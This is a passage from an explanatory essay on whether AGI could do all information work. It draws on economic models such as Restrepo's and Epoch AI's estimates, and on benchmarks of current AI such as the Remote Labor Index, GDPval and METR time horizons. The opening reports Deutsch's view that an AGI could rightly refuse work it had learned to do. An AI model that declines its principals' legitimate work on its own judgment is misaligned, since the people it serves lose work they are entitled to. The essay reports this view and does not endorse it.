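The four premises don't cover laws, customers' preferences or the machine's willingness to work, so they don't directly support the replacement claim. Deutsch thinks willingness would be an obstacle. His AGI could learn chess and then refuse to play, and he thinks building one that couldn't refuse would be as wrong as raising a child without the capacity to choose its own path in life. If he is right, an AGI might be able to do all information work but decline to do most of it. Definitions based on paid work don't require this independence,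 and a company looking for workers would presumably try to avoid it.

### One general system or many narrow ones?

Developers could also try to automate information work with a separate program for each task. Narrow programs, such as the one in a pocket calculator, are often cheaper to run than a general system. A general system has to make up for this in other ways, such as by spreading its training cost across many tasks.

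Suppose a narrow program costs $5 million to develop for each task, while a general system costs $2 billion to train and another $100,000 to adapt to each task. These invented figures give the following totals.

| Number of tasks | Separate narrow programs | One general system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.5 billion | $2.01 billion |
| 1,000 | $5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 10,000 | $50 billion | $3 billion |

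The general system becomes cheaper than separate programs at a little over 400 tasks. Information work includes many thousands of tasks, and most are too rare to justify a program of their own. Nobody would spend $5 million on software for settling disputes about beekeeping insurance, but a general system might handle them with no extra training.

A general system can also use what it learned on one task to do another, which is called transfer. A model that has learned to follow an argument in legal texts has some of what it needs to follow one in a medical paper. Programs built for a single task each have to learn this separately, and an unusual task may have too few examples to learn from.

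Small unplanned tasks inside ordinary jobs may matter even more. A bookkeeper mostly enters invoices, but one day a supplier sends a photograph of a handwritten receipt, and the next day two customers turn out to have the same name. Suppose she has 50 tasks a day and narrow programs can handle 98% of them. On average, one task a day will still need a person, so the company has to keep somebody available who understands the accounts. A system that can handle the remaining 2% is therefore worth far more than 2% of the bookkeeper's salary.

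In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people should picture advanced AI as comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform a kind of task, rather than as a single mind pursuing goals. Shah's (2019) summary of the report gives translating languages and diagnosing diseases as examples. AI research is also one of the tasks, so services gradually take over the work of building new services. The abstract of *Reframing Superintelligence* describes the possible result as "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks".

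In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in his term means what "general" means in AGI. He avoided "AGI" because people take it to mean an AGI agent. In his picture, developers can still build agents as products for particular purposes, but agents don't drive progress.

Drexler's view is compatible with the ability claim if the claim covers a collection of services. Such a collection could automate all information work without anyone building a drop-in remote worker. But it would also have to handle the bookkeeper's odd receipt, so something would have to notice the problem, choose suitable services or build a new one, and combine the results. If the collection could do this quickly for any task, customers could hardly distinguish it from a single general system. Drexler and people who expect a single AGI disagree mainly about how the parts would fit together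 and who would direct them, and much less about how much work machines could do. Current technology falls between a single system and a collection of services, since companies train one broad language model and then build many specialized products on it.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

The ability claim can be true while the cost claim is false, and the economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out mathematically how that could happen. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy that has developed AGI and keeps adding computing power. For each kind of work, he writes

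$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

Here $\omega$ is a kind of work, such as bookkeeping, and $X(\omega)$ is how much of it gets done. $L(\omega)$ is the amount that people do, $Q(\omega)$ is the computing power used for it, and $\alpha(\omega)$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If $\alpha$ is 20 for bookkeeping, then 100 hours of human work and 400 computer-hours produce as much as 120 hours of human work.

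Before AGI, $\alpha$ is infinite for some kinds of work, because no amount of computing power can do them. Restrepo defines AGI as the know-how that makes $\alpha$ finite for every kind of work, including physical work that computers do by controlling machines. This is the ability claim applied to the whole economy. Even when finite, $\alpha$ can be enormous, and Restrepo stresses that AGI makes it feasible to automate everything without making it practical.

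He treats the "human touch" in the same way. An AI therapist that was always available and knew its patient perfectly might make up for not being human, and if this took a lot of computing power, $\alpha$ would be high. This is plausible for patients who want to feel better, but not for those who specifically want a human to listen to them, because no amount of computing power can make a machine human.

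Restrepo also assumes that computing power will grow without limit. He puts the world's present capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations per second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach $10^{54}$. Estimates for one human brain range from $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$.

He then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is work without which the economy cannot keep growing. If its amount stayed fixed while everything else grew, its value would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and logistics. Restrepo called the rest accessory work in a July 2025 draft and renamed it supplementary work in the October version. The economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it, and its value stays within bounds. He suggests literature, design, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics, but stresses that these are only illustrations.

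In the long run, machines take on all the bottleneck work. If people did all the planning of power grids and machines did everything else, the machines' output would grow every year while the amount of planning stayed the same. Eventually the lack of planning would hold back the rest of the economy, and the price of planning would soar, making it profitable to move some computing power into planning. Human planners could still keep working alongside the machines.

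Economists might object that machines and people would divide the work, citing David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. It holds that two trading partners both gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. Restrepo replies that the principle doesn't require both partners to specialize completely. When one partner is much larger, it ends up producing both goods, and an AGI economy would eventually be far larger than the human one.

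Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, computing power and labor stop depending on each other. In many standard models of an economy without AGI, they are multiplied together, so output falls to nothing if either is missing. With AGI, they are added. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_{s} \text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

$Y$ is total output, $Q$ is total computing power, and $A$ is the extra output from one more unit of computing power. $H(s)$ is the number of people with skill $s$. $\text{CEU}(s)$, short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replace one of those people at the most computing-intensive work they can do. People therefore add to output in the same way as extra computing power.

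In the following invented example, 100 units of computing power could replace the entire workforce, and each unit adds $1 of output.

| Computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 units | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 units | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Wages stay the same while labor's share of output falls toward zero. Nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the computers.

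The cost of computing also limits each person's pay. Suppose replacing one hour of a person's work takes 20 computer-hours at $2 each (also invented figures). No employer will pay that person more than $40 an hour, because a machine can do the same work for $40. In Restrepo's model, the wage for bottleneck work eventually settles at this limit. The limit would fall to $10 if better software needed only 5 computer-hours, and rise to $80 if computing cost $4 an hour. In the long run of the model, the number of computer-hours needed and the price of each one both level off. Computing never becomes free, because an extra unit of it can always produce something of value.

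People may keep doing accessory work even though AGI could do it. Suppose that writing the history of a small town also takes 20 computer-hours for each human hour, but so many people enjoy this work that they do it for $25 an hour. Computing would cost $40 to replace $25 of labor, so people keep the work. Restrepo's general explanation is that these tasks already have so many workers that their wages are too low to justify using scarce computing power. Several of his examples, such as literature and design, are largely information work. The cost claim and the replacement claim are both false for such work, even when the ability claim is assumed to be true. But the pay for this work stays below the limit, so it can't be a source of ever-rising wages.

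Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, use the old methods and earn what they used to. This argument requires labor and computing power to be the only scarce resources. If data centers outbid everybody else for land and energy, the people in the zone could not produce what they did before. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources too.

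A total can also hide large losses for particular workers. If computing power limits automation, wages change gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. But if the limit is missing software, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a task. Workers who were well paid because only they could do it would then earn no more than the cost of the computing that replaces them.

### Would people actually switch?

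Restrepo's model assumes competitive markets and leaves out laws, habits and loyalty to human workers. Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, discusses several of these assumptions in his draft *Taking AGI Literally*. He also defines AGI as able to do every human task, including physical ones. He admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what a world with such machines would be like.

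One objection is that companies take decades to adopt a new technology. Cunningham supposes that AGI doubles the economy's potential output every year, while actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times the starting level and actual output has more than doubled. This is a good reply to the claim that slow adoption would prevent rapid growth. It supports the replacement claim less well, because actual output would still be less than a tenth of potential output, and people might be doing a good deal of work that AGI could do.

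Another objection is that customers will pay extra for a human teacher or therapist even when they can't tell the difference. Cunningham answers that for two centuries people have mostly done the opposite, for instance by listening to recordings instead of local musicians. He adds that a preference for human services would affect how much income goes to workers, but would not stop the output of everything else from growing. This seems right, but some human work could still survive, just as some people still earn a living from live music.

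### If machines did all remote work

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, has estimated how the US economy would change if machines took over all remote work, meaning work that people can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. The study doesn't predict whether or when this will happen. It began with O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in nearly 1,000 occupations. The researcher used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each task as remote or not based on its description, then checked a small random sample by hand and found the labels accurate.

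About 34% of tasks could be done remotely, but only about 13% of occupations had five most important tasks that could all be done remotely, or 18% counting just the top three. Much information work is therefore part of jobs that also require someone to be present, such as a nurse's record-keeping or a builder's estimates. Automating all information work would change most occupations but completely automate only a minority.

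An earlier study by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for about 46% of wages. Epoch AI suggests that the results differ partly because the earlier study concerned the pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person.

The effect on output depends on how easily remote work can stand in for in-person work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When it is below 1, the two kinds of work depend heavily on each other, and making one of them abundant soon stops helping. Farming, for instance, shrank to 1–2% of the US economy as machines took it over. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the abundant kind can take over more of the economy, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. The study uses a standard formula:

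$$Y = A\left[a R^{\rho} + (1-a) N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$R$ is the amount of remote work, $N$ is the amount of other work, $a$ controls how important remote work is, and $A$ is the general level of technology. Both of the study's main scenarios increase the number of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000, set the initial share of remote work at 34%, and assume that about half of displaced workers move to in-person work. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the US economy roughly doubles. With $\sigma$ at 10, it grows more than tenfold, which the researcher considers more likely.

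A simplified calculation with the same formula shows how much the result depends on $\sigma$. It assumes that remote work accounts for 34% of current income, that the amount of remote work increases 100-fold, and that nobody changes jobs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 4.8 times |
| 4 | 26 times |
| 10 | 31 times |

If half of the displaced workers take in-person jobs, the lowest figure rises to about 1.9. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from whether in-person work becomes a bottleneck.

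The evidence for a high value is not very strong. The low value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, which are poor substitutes because people have to eat. For the high value, the study relies partly on the pandemic, when roughly a third of US workers moved to remote work and output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. But an accountant who works at home does the same work in a different place, so this is weak evidence that more accounting could make up for fewer plumbers. Research on skilled and unskilled labor seems more relevant. Most estimates from that research are between 1 and 3, and the true value may be nearer 4 because studies that found low values were more likely to be published.

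Epoch AI accepts that the pandemic may show only that a large share of work can be done remotely, but argues that the economic effect would still be very large. A large share could be enough to double output, but not necessarily to raise it tenfold. If $\sigma$ were 0.5 and nobody changed jobs, remote work would have to make up 90% of the economy for an unlimited supply of it to raise output tenfold.

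The study also assumes that a digital worker would use $10^{14}$ operations per second. Ten billion digital workers would then need the equivalent of about 250 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and the study describes this as achievable in the early 2030s. Restrepo cites estimates for the human brain that are 100 to 10,000 times higher. If a digital worker needed that much computing power, the same chips could run only 1 million to 100 million of them.

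## How much information work can AI do now, and what limits the rest?

Epoch AI's estimate assumes machines that can do all remote work, whereas present systems can do part of it. In November 2026, the best system completed 41% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% a year earlier. But when Epoch AI tested some of the newest models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for employees.

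Some limits come from what AI systems can't yet do, and a better system might overcome them. Others, such as laws and customers' preferences, would apply even to a machine that could do everything. Only the first kind could count against the ability claim, that AGI could do every information task people can do.

### Real freelance projects

The most direct test is to give an AI system a job that somebody has already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 such projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular list of instruments. Each project includes the client's instructions, the necessary files and the work the freelancer delivered. The average project took the freelancer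 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise these averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
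| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the November 10 leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, so only the top model was near 40%.

Part of the rise reflects better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that systems tested by July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software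 than the first systems, and it scored only about 4%. Most of the later improvement therefore probably comes from the models and the critic.

AI systems do best at producing sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports, and at looking up data. They have the most trouble when many files have to be consistent, such as images of the same house from different angles. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* finds that 46% of earlier systems' failed projects looked amateurish and 36% were incomplete, with some having both faults.

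Some failures are hard to spot. One client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a badly malformed 3D model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge in place of the human evaluators. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.3%. A customer who relied on an AI system like this to check the work would have accepted many projects that the human evaluators rejected.

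The results also bear on the cost claim. In July, the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had cost that much, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, because it took more than six attempts on average to get one. That is more than the average freelancer charged. The real figure was lower because most attempts stayed under the cap. At a success rate of 41%, the same cap gives about $360 per acceptable project. Neither figure includes the time a person spends checking which attempts succeeded.

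After the November results, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. The doubling rate fits the table, but the score can't double twice more, since it can't exceed 100%. A score of 41% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work, because the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to clients, such as tutoring, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including much programming.

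### Tasks written by professionals

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer, all from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals from each occupation wrote 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320. A task takes a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a price quote that meets international standards. Experts compare the AI system's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

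In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best official result on this test. The experts preferred its work to the professionals' 60% of the time and called it a tie 14% of the time. If each tie counts as half a win, it scored 67%, above the 50% that would make it equal to the professionals.

Yet hardly any of the 44 occupations had disappeared. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho argues that GDPval, like most benchmarks, uses tasks that are tidier than real work and have a clear end, because researchers want tests they can run quickly and often. Brand and Burnham add that GDPval's tasks supply all the necessary information at the start. The system never has to find out what a client wants, respond to comments or remember a company's policies. About 5% of the tasks are also set in the past. One asks for a forecast-like analysis of the energy market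 in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a system that can look up what happened.

This is a good criticism of using GDPval to predict job losses, but a weaker criticism of the AI systems, because they might be able to ask about a client's wishes if the test allowed it.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests AI systems on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The system has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. In February the top score was 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Mercor has revised the tasks since February, so the two scores may not be comparable, but disorganized files no longer seem to be a major obstacle. However, the tasks take an expert only about two hours and still come with complete instructions.

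*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether AI improves at one kind of work at a time or at everything together. It used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI did on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This is compatible with the jump on the Remote Labor Index, where the best score more than doubled between July and November, because that index is pass or fail. If many projects are just below what a client would accept, a moderate improvement in quality can make a large number of them pass at once.

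### Using a computer, and working for longer

Much office work consists of clicking through software designed for people. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate a computer, and AutomationBench tests whether it can automate business workflows. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's own reported scores for GPT-6 Astra as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An assistant who got more than a quarter of such tasks wrong would need close supervision. Both tests also begin after somebody has decided what needs doing, which is the difficult part of many jobs.

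METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It collects tasks, mainly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours.

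In early 2026 the 50% horizon was 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't use them to measure the strongest models reliably.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most employers. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were nearly five hours at 50% and about half an hour at 80%. The relevant figure depends on how easily someone can recognize a failure. A programmer who can run a test in a minute may be happy with a tool that works half the time, because she can try again. A payroll clerk may not discover a mistake until the staff complain, so even an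 80% success rate is too low for that job.

The horizons also apply mainly to software. Ho cites a finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, which could reduce five hours to three minutes. On the Remote Labor Index, models succeed about as often on projects that took freelancers a long time as on short ones. They can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but may fail to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do every two-day office job.

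### What happens in workplaces

In February 2026 Ho tried to get AI to do three tasks from his own job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, even after about forty comments from him, had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. AI did worst at the task Ho found most tedious, which was copying an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the article but made up the footnotes.

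Epoch AI has since turned this into a regular test. It gives models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results as it would judge a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

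Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't save 65% of the time. If a report has a wrong number on every third page, somebody has to check every page. These results come from one small research organization, and work at an insurance office might be easier or harder for AI. But they cover much of what the larger benchmarks leave out, such as gathering background information and following a particular workplace's habits.

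The evidence from software companies is similar. A study of 802 developers found that AI roughly doubled the number of code submissions (He et al., 2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Customers use released software, so the 30% figure is probably the better guide to what AI has added.

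AI companies use their own models heavily, but people there still do much of the work. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so a success rate that includes those tasks overstates what the agents can do alone. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3 times.

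Freelancers might be the first to lose work, because a client can replace them without firing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. These findings show that some clients hire people to work with AI, but they are much weaker evidence about clients who used ChatGPT instead of hiring anyone, since those clients may never have posted a job. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products create work.

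### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* that much of the knowledge that keeps an organization running isn't written down. A new sales assistant, for example, soon learns which customers will accept a late delivery and which manager has to approve a discount, although no manual mentions either. When Henry Ford began mass-producing cars, delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited his factories because the blueprints didn't show how the workers organized production and solved problems from day to day. Toyota's methods were hard to copy for the same reason.

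Frey raises two objections to the idea that companies could record everything with cameras and microphones and train AI on the result. Workers under surveillance might not share what they know, and recording everything would conflict with European privacy law. Even a complete recording might not explain why an experienced worker ignored one warning light and stopped the machine for another.

A better reply is that new employees also lack this knowledge, but they acquire it without recording the whole company. They ask questions, make mistakes and remember the answers. Current AI systems are poor at learning this way. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* reports a discussion from around the start of 2025 among AI researchers, founders and economists, who expected learning and memory to be among the last barriers. One example was a support specialist at a software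 company, who has to keep up with new faults and know when to ask for help, whom to ask and what to ask for.

This limits current systems, but it doesn't show that AGI couldn't do the work. A machine that learned as well as a person could pick up unwritten knowledge as a new employee does, if its colleagues talked to it. But it would lose some of the advantage of copying. What one copy learned about a company's customers might be useless at another company, or confidential, so each employer would have to pay for some of the training again.

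### Errors in long jobs

A job with many steps can fail even if each step is fairly reliable. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, it will finish a ten-step job correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

This calculation helps to explain why a system can look excellent in a demonstration and fail at a week's work. It also shows how much a small improvement can matter, since increasing the success rate at each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing fifty steps from 8% to 61%.

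The calculation assumes that errors at each step are independent, which is often false because mistakes tend to occur together. If a system misreads the instructions 5% of the time but otherwise does everything correctly, it completes the whole job 95% of the time, however many steps there are. This may partly explain why long projects on the Remote Labor Index don't fail more often than short ones.

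The calculation also assumes that nobody notices a mistake in time. People make mistakes constantly but still finish long jobs because they check their work. If a check catches and corrects four out of five errors, a system that is right 95% of the time becomes right 99% of the time, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 90%. Adding a critic improved results on the Remote Labor Index for this reason. But the AI judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. A checker that can't operate the design software will miss the same faults as the system that made them.

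Accumulating errors limit what a system can do at a given level of reliability, but that limit isn't permanent. They also aren't an objection to AGI in particular, because a machine that matched people would have to catch mistakes as well as they do.

### The part that stays slow

Automating most of a job may help less than one would expect. A report takes ten hours, nine for research and writing and one for meetings with the client. If AI reduces the nine hours to nothing, the report still takes an hour, so the work is ten times faster and can't get any faster than that. If AI makes the nine hours ten times faster, the total is 1.9 hours and the work is only about five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the general formula is

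$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes.

Coding activity rose to 2.8 times its old level, while releases rose to only 1.3 times theirs. The same formula could explain this gap if writing code had made up about 36% of the work behind a release and the rest, such as testing, reviewing and deciding what to build, took as long as before. This is only a rough illustration, because the extra code may also have been less useful.

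Ho describes the same effect in his own job. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews by thinking of questions. If Claude becomes better at that, they will still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions. He thinks the difficult part of a job can shift like this surprisingly often, so forecasts that reduce a job to one task will tend to predict its automation too early. But he expects the last difficult part to be automated eventually.

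The tasks AI can't do limit speed more than they protect jobs. Suppose ten people each spend an hour with clients for every nine hours they spend writing reports. If AI does all the writing, one person can handle the clients of all ten. The other nine keep their jobs only if clients want many more reports, or if each client needs to work with the person who knows them.

Frey makes a broader version of the argument, that an invention is only as good as its weakest part. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because one rubber seal failed in the cold. AGI might design a drug in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to run the clinical trials, get the drug approved and manufacture it. Frey adds that AGI would have to outperform people working with AGI, not just people working alone. In 2023, researchers showed that an amateur could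 reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions, so a machine that seems unbeatable may have weaknesses that a person can make up for.

This is plausible for today's systems, but it may not last. For some years people working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the people seem to add little or nothing. If AGI can do every information task, any work that stays slow must be physical or something people don't want a machine to do.

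### Physical work

A clinical trial takes years mainly because drugs take time to affect the body, and more thinking can't shorten that time. Another limit is that in most jobs, using a computer is "just one task among many", according to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Epoch AI similarly found that about a third of US tasks can be done remotely, but far fewer whole occupations can.

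Robots may reduce this limit. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, and that it outperformed most specialized systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. These are the company's own claims, and plumbing is much harder than unscrewing a cap.

Physical work is outside information work by definition, so it is not evidence against the ability claim, but it does limit how many jobs would disappear if the claim were true. Some information work also depends on physical work. For example, an insurance assessor needs to know what a damaged roof looks like. An AGI could assess the damage from photographs, but a person or a drone would have to take them.

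### Who answers for mistakes?

If an accountant signs false accounts, a court can fine her or a professional body can take away her license. Neither penalty would have much effect on a machine. Frey argues that people would become unnecessary only if responsibility could be automated along with thinking.

But companies are already responsible for things that no individual decided. A bank that charges the wrong interest because of a software error must refund the money, although nobody can punish the software. A company that sells or uses an AGI could likewise accept responsibility for the system's mistakes and buy insurance against them. Insurers might charge a lot at first because they would have no record of past errors.

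Where the law requires a human signature, the amount of work that still needs people depends on how carefully the signer has to check. If a lawyer needs six minutes to review a contract that used to take her an hour to write, she can handle as many contracts as ten lawyers did before. If she has to repeat all the research before signing, AI saves her very little time. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more of their time delegating and checking as AI does more of the work. Responsibility limits whether and how people use AGI, but not what it could do, and governments can change the rules.

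### Work that people might keep even if AGI were better at it

The economist Daniel Susskind defines AGI as machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people. He assumes such machines exist and asks what paid work would be left for people. He finds three limits on automation.

Comparative advantage, which Restrepo's model also takes into account, is one reason for people to keep doing some work that AI does better. Suppose an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 customer calls in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer 10 calls. In the time it takes to answer one call, the AI system could have drafted half a contract, but the person only a tenth of one. As long as there aren't enough AI systems to do everything, it makes sense for people to answer calls.

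Comparative advantage can show that people would still have useful work to do, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. As Susskind recognizes, it may pay almost nothing. As in Restrepo's model, the cost of the machine caps the wage. If the AI system costs $2 an hour, a person who answers ten calls an hour can earn at most 50 cents an hour.

Another limit is that people sometimes prefer that a person do the work. Machines have played better chess than people for decades, yet people still watch human champions because they enjoy seeing what a person can achieve. Some buyers want a painting or a suit because a person made it. Others want sympathy from someone who can feel it, for instance when they are dying. These preferences may weaken if machines become much better or cheaper, and Susskind thinks people could even come to prefer art made by machines. They also seem to apply to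 only a small part of information work, since few people care whether a person prepared their tax return.

Some therapy patients want a human listener, which no machine can be. This limit blurs the line between what AGI could do and what people would use it for. But a definition of AGI based on ability doesn't require a machine to be human, because being human isn't an ability.

Susskind's remaining limit is moral. Many people believe that a human should sentence a criminal or decide whether to fire a weapon, even if a machine would do it better. Some also think that people must decide what goals an AGI should have. How long such a limit lasts depends on the reason for it. People who want human judges because humans explain their decisions better would lose that reason if machines came to explain them better, while people who think only a fellow human has the right to judge a person could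 object to any machine. But a court that keeps human judges for this second reason can still let machines do the research and draft the opinions, so even a permanent moral limit may reserve little more than the final decision for humans.

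## Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Predictions about what AGI would do to office work assume that a machine could have general intelligence. Some researchers deny that anything could, including a person, usually because no system can be good at everything. That is true, but some systems could still be much more general than others, as Goertzel believes. To show that the concept is empty, critics would also have to show that it isn't useful to distinguish degrees of generality.

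### No free lunch

According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. The best-known version comes from a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready.

A small example shows why this is true. A shop may be open or closed on each of three days, so there are eight possible schedules. Two learners find out whether it was open on Monday and Tuesday, and each has to predict Wednesday. One expects Wednesday to be like Tuesday, and the other expects the opposite.

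| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Predicts "same as Tuesday" | Predicts "opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | Right | Wrong |
| Open | Open | Closed | Wrong | Right |
| Open | Closed | Open | Wrong | Right |
| Open | Closed | Closed | Right | Wrong |
| Closed | Open | Open | Right | Wrong |
| Closed | Open | Closed | Wrong | Right |
| Closed | Closed | Open | Wrong | Right |
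| Closed | Closed | Closed | Right | Wrong |
| **Total right** | | | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

A cleverer rule would do no better. Whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, exactly two schedules fit, one with the shop open on Wednesday and one with it closed, and any prediction is right for exactly one of them. Schedules can be paired this way for any number of days, so every learner averages 50% on the days it hasn't seen, across all possible schedules.

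In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Togelius (2025) argues that if AGI means a system that can do everything, and "everything" means every possible problem within a fixed time, then the theorem makes AGI impossible. The example supports this, since each learner is wrong about half of the schedules. Togelius adds that nobody knows how to define the space of all possible problems, or whether it would have much to do with the problems people care about.

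His last doubt also suggests why the theorem does little to undermine more modest ideas of AGI. Counting all eight schedules equally amounts to assuming that the shopkeeper tosses a coin every morning. Nobody can predict fair coin tosses, but real shopkeepers have habits. Suppose 40% of shops open on all three days, 40% stay closed on all three, and the rest are spread evenly over the other six schedules. The learner that expects Wednesday to be like Tuesday is now right 87% of the time and its rival 13%, although neither has changed its method.

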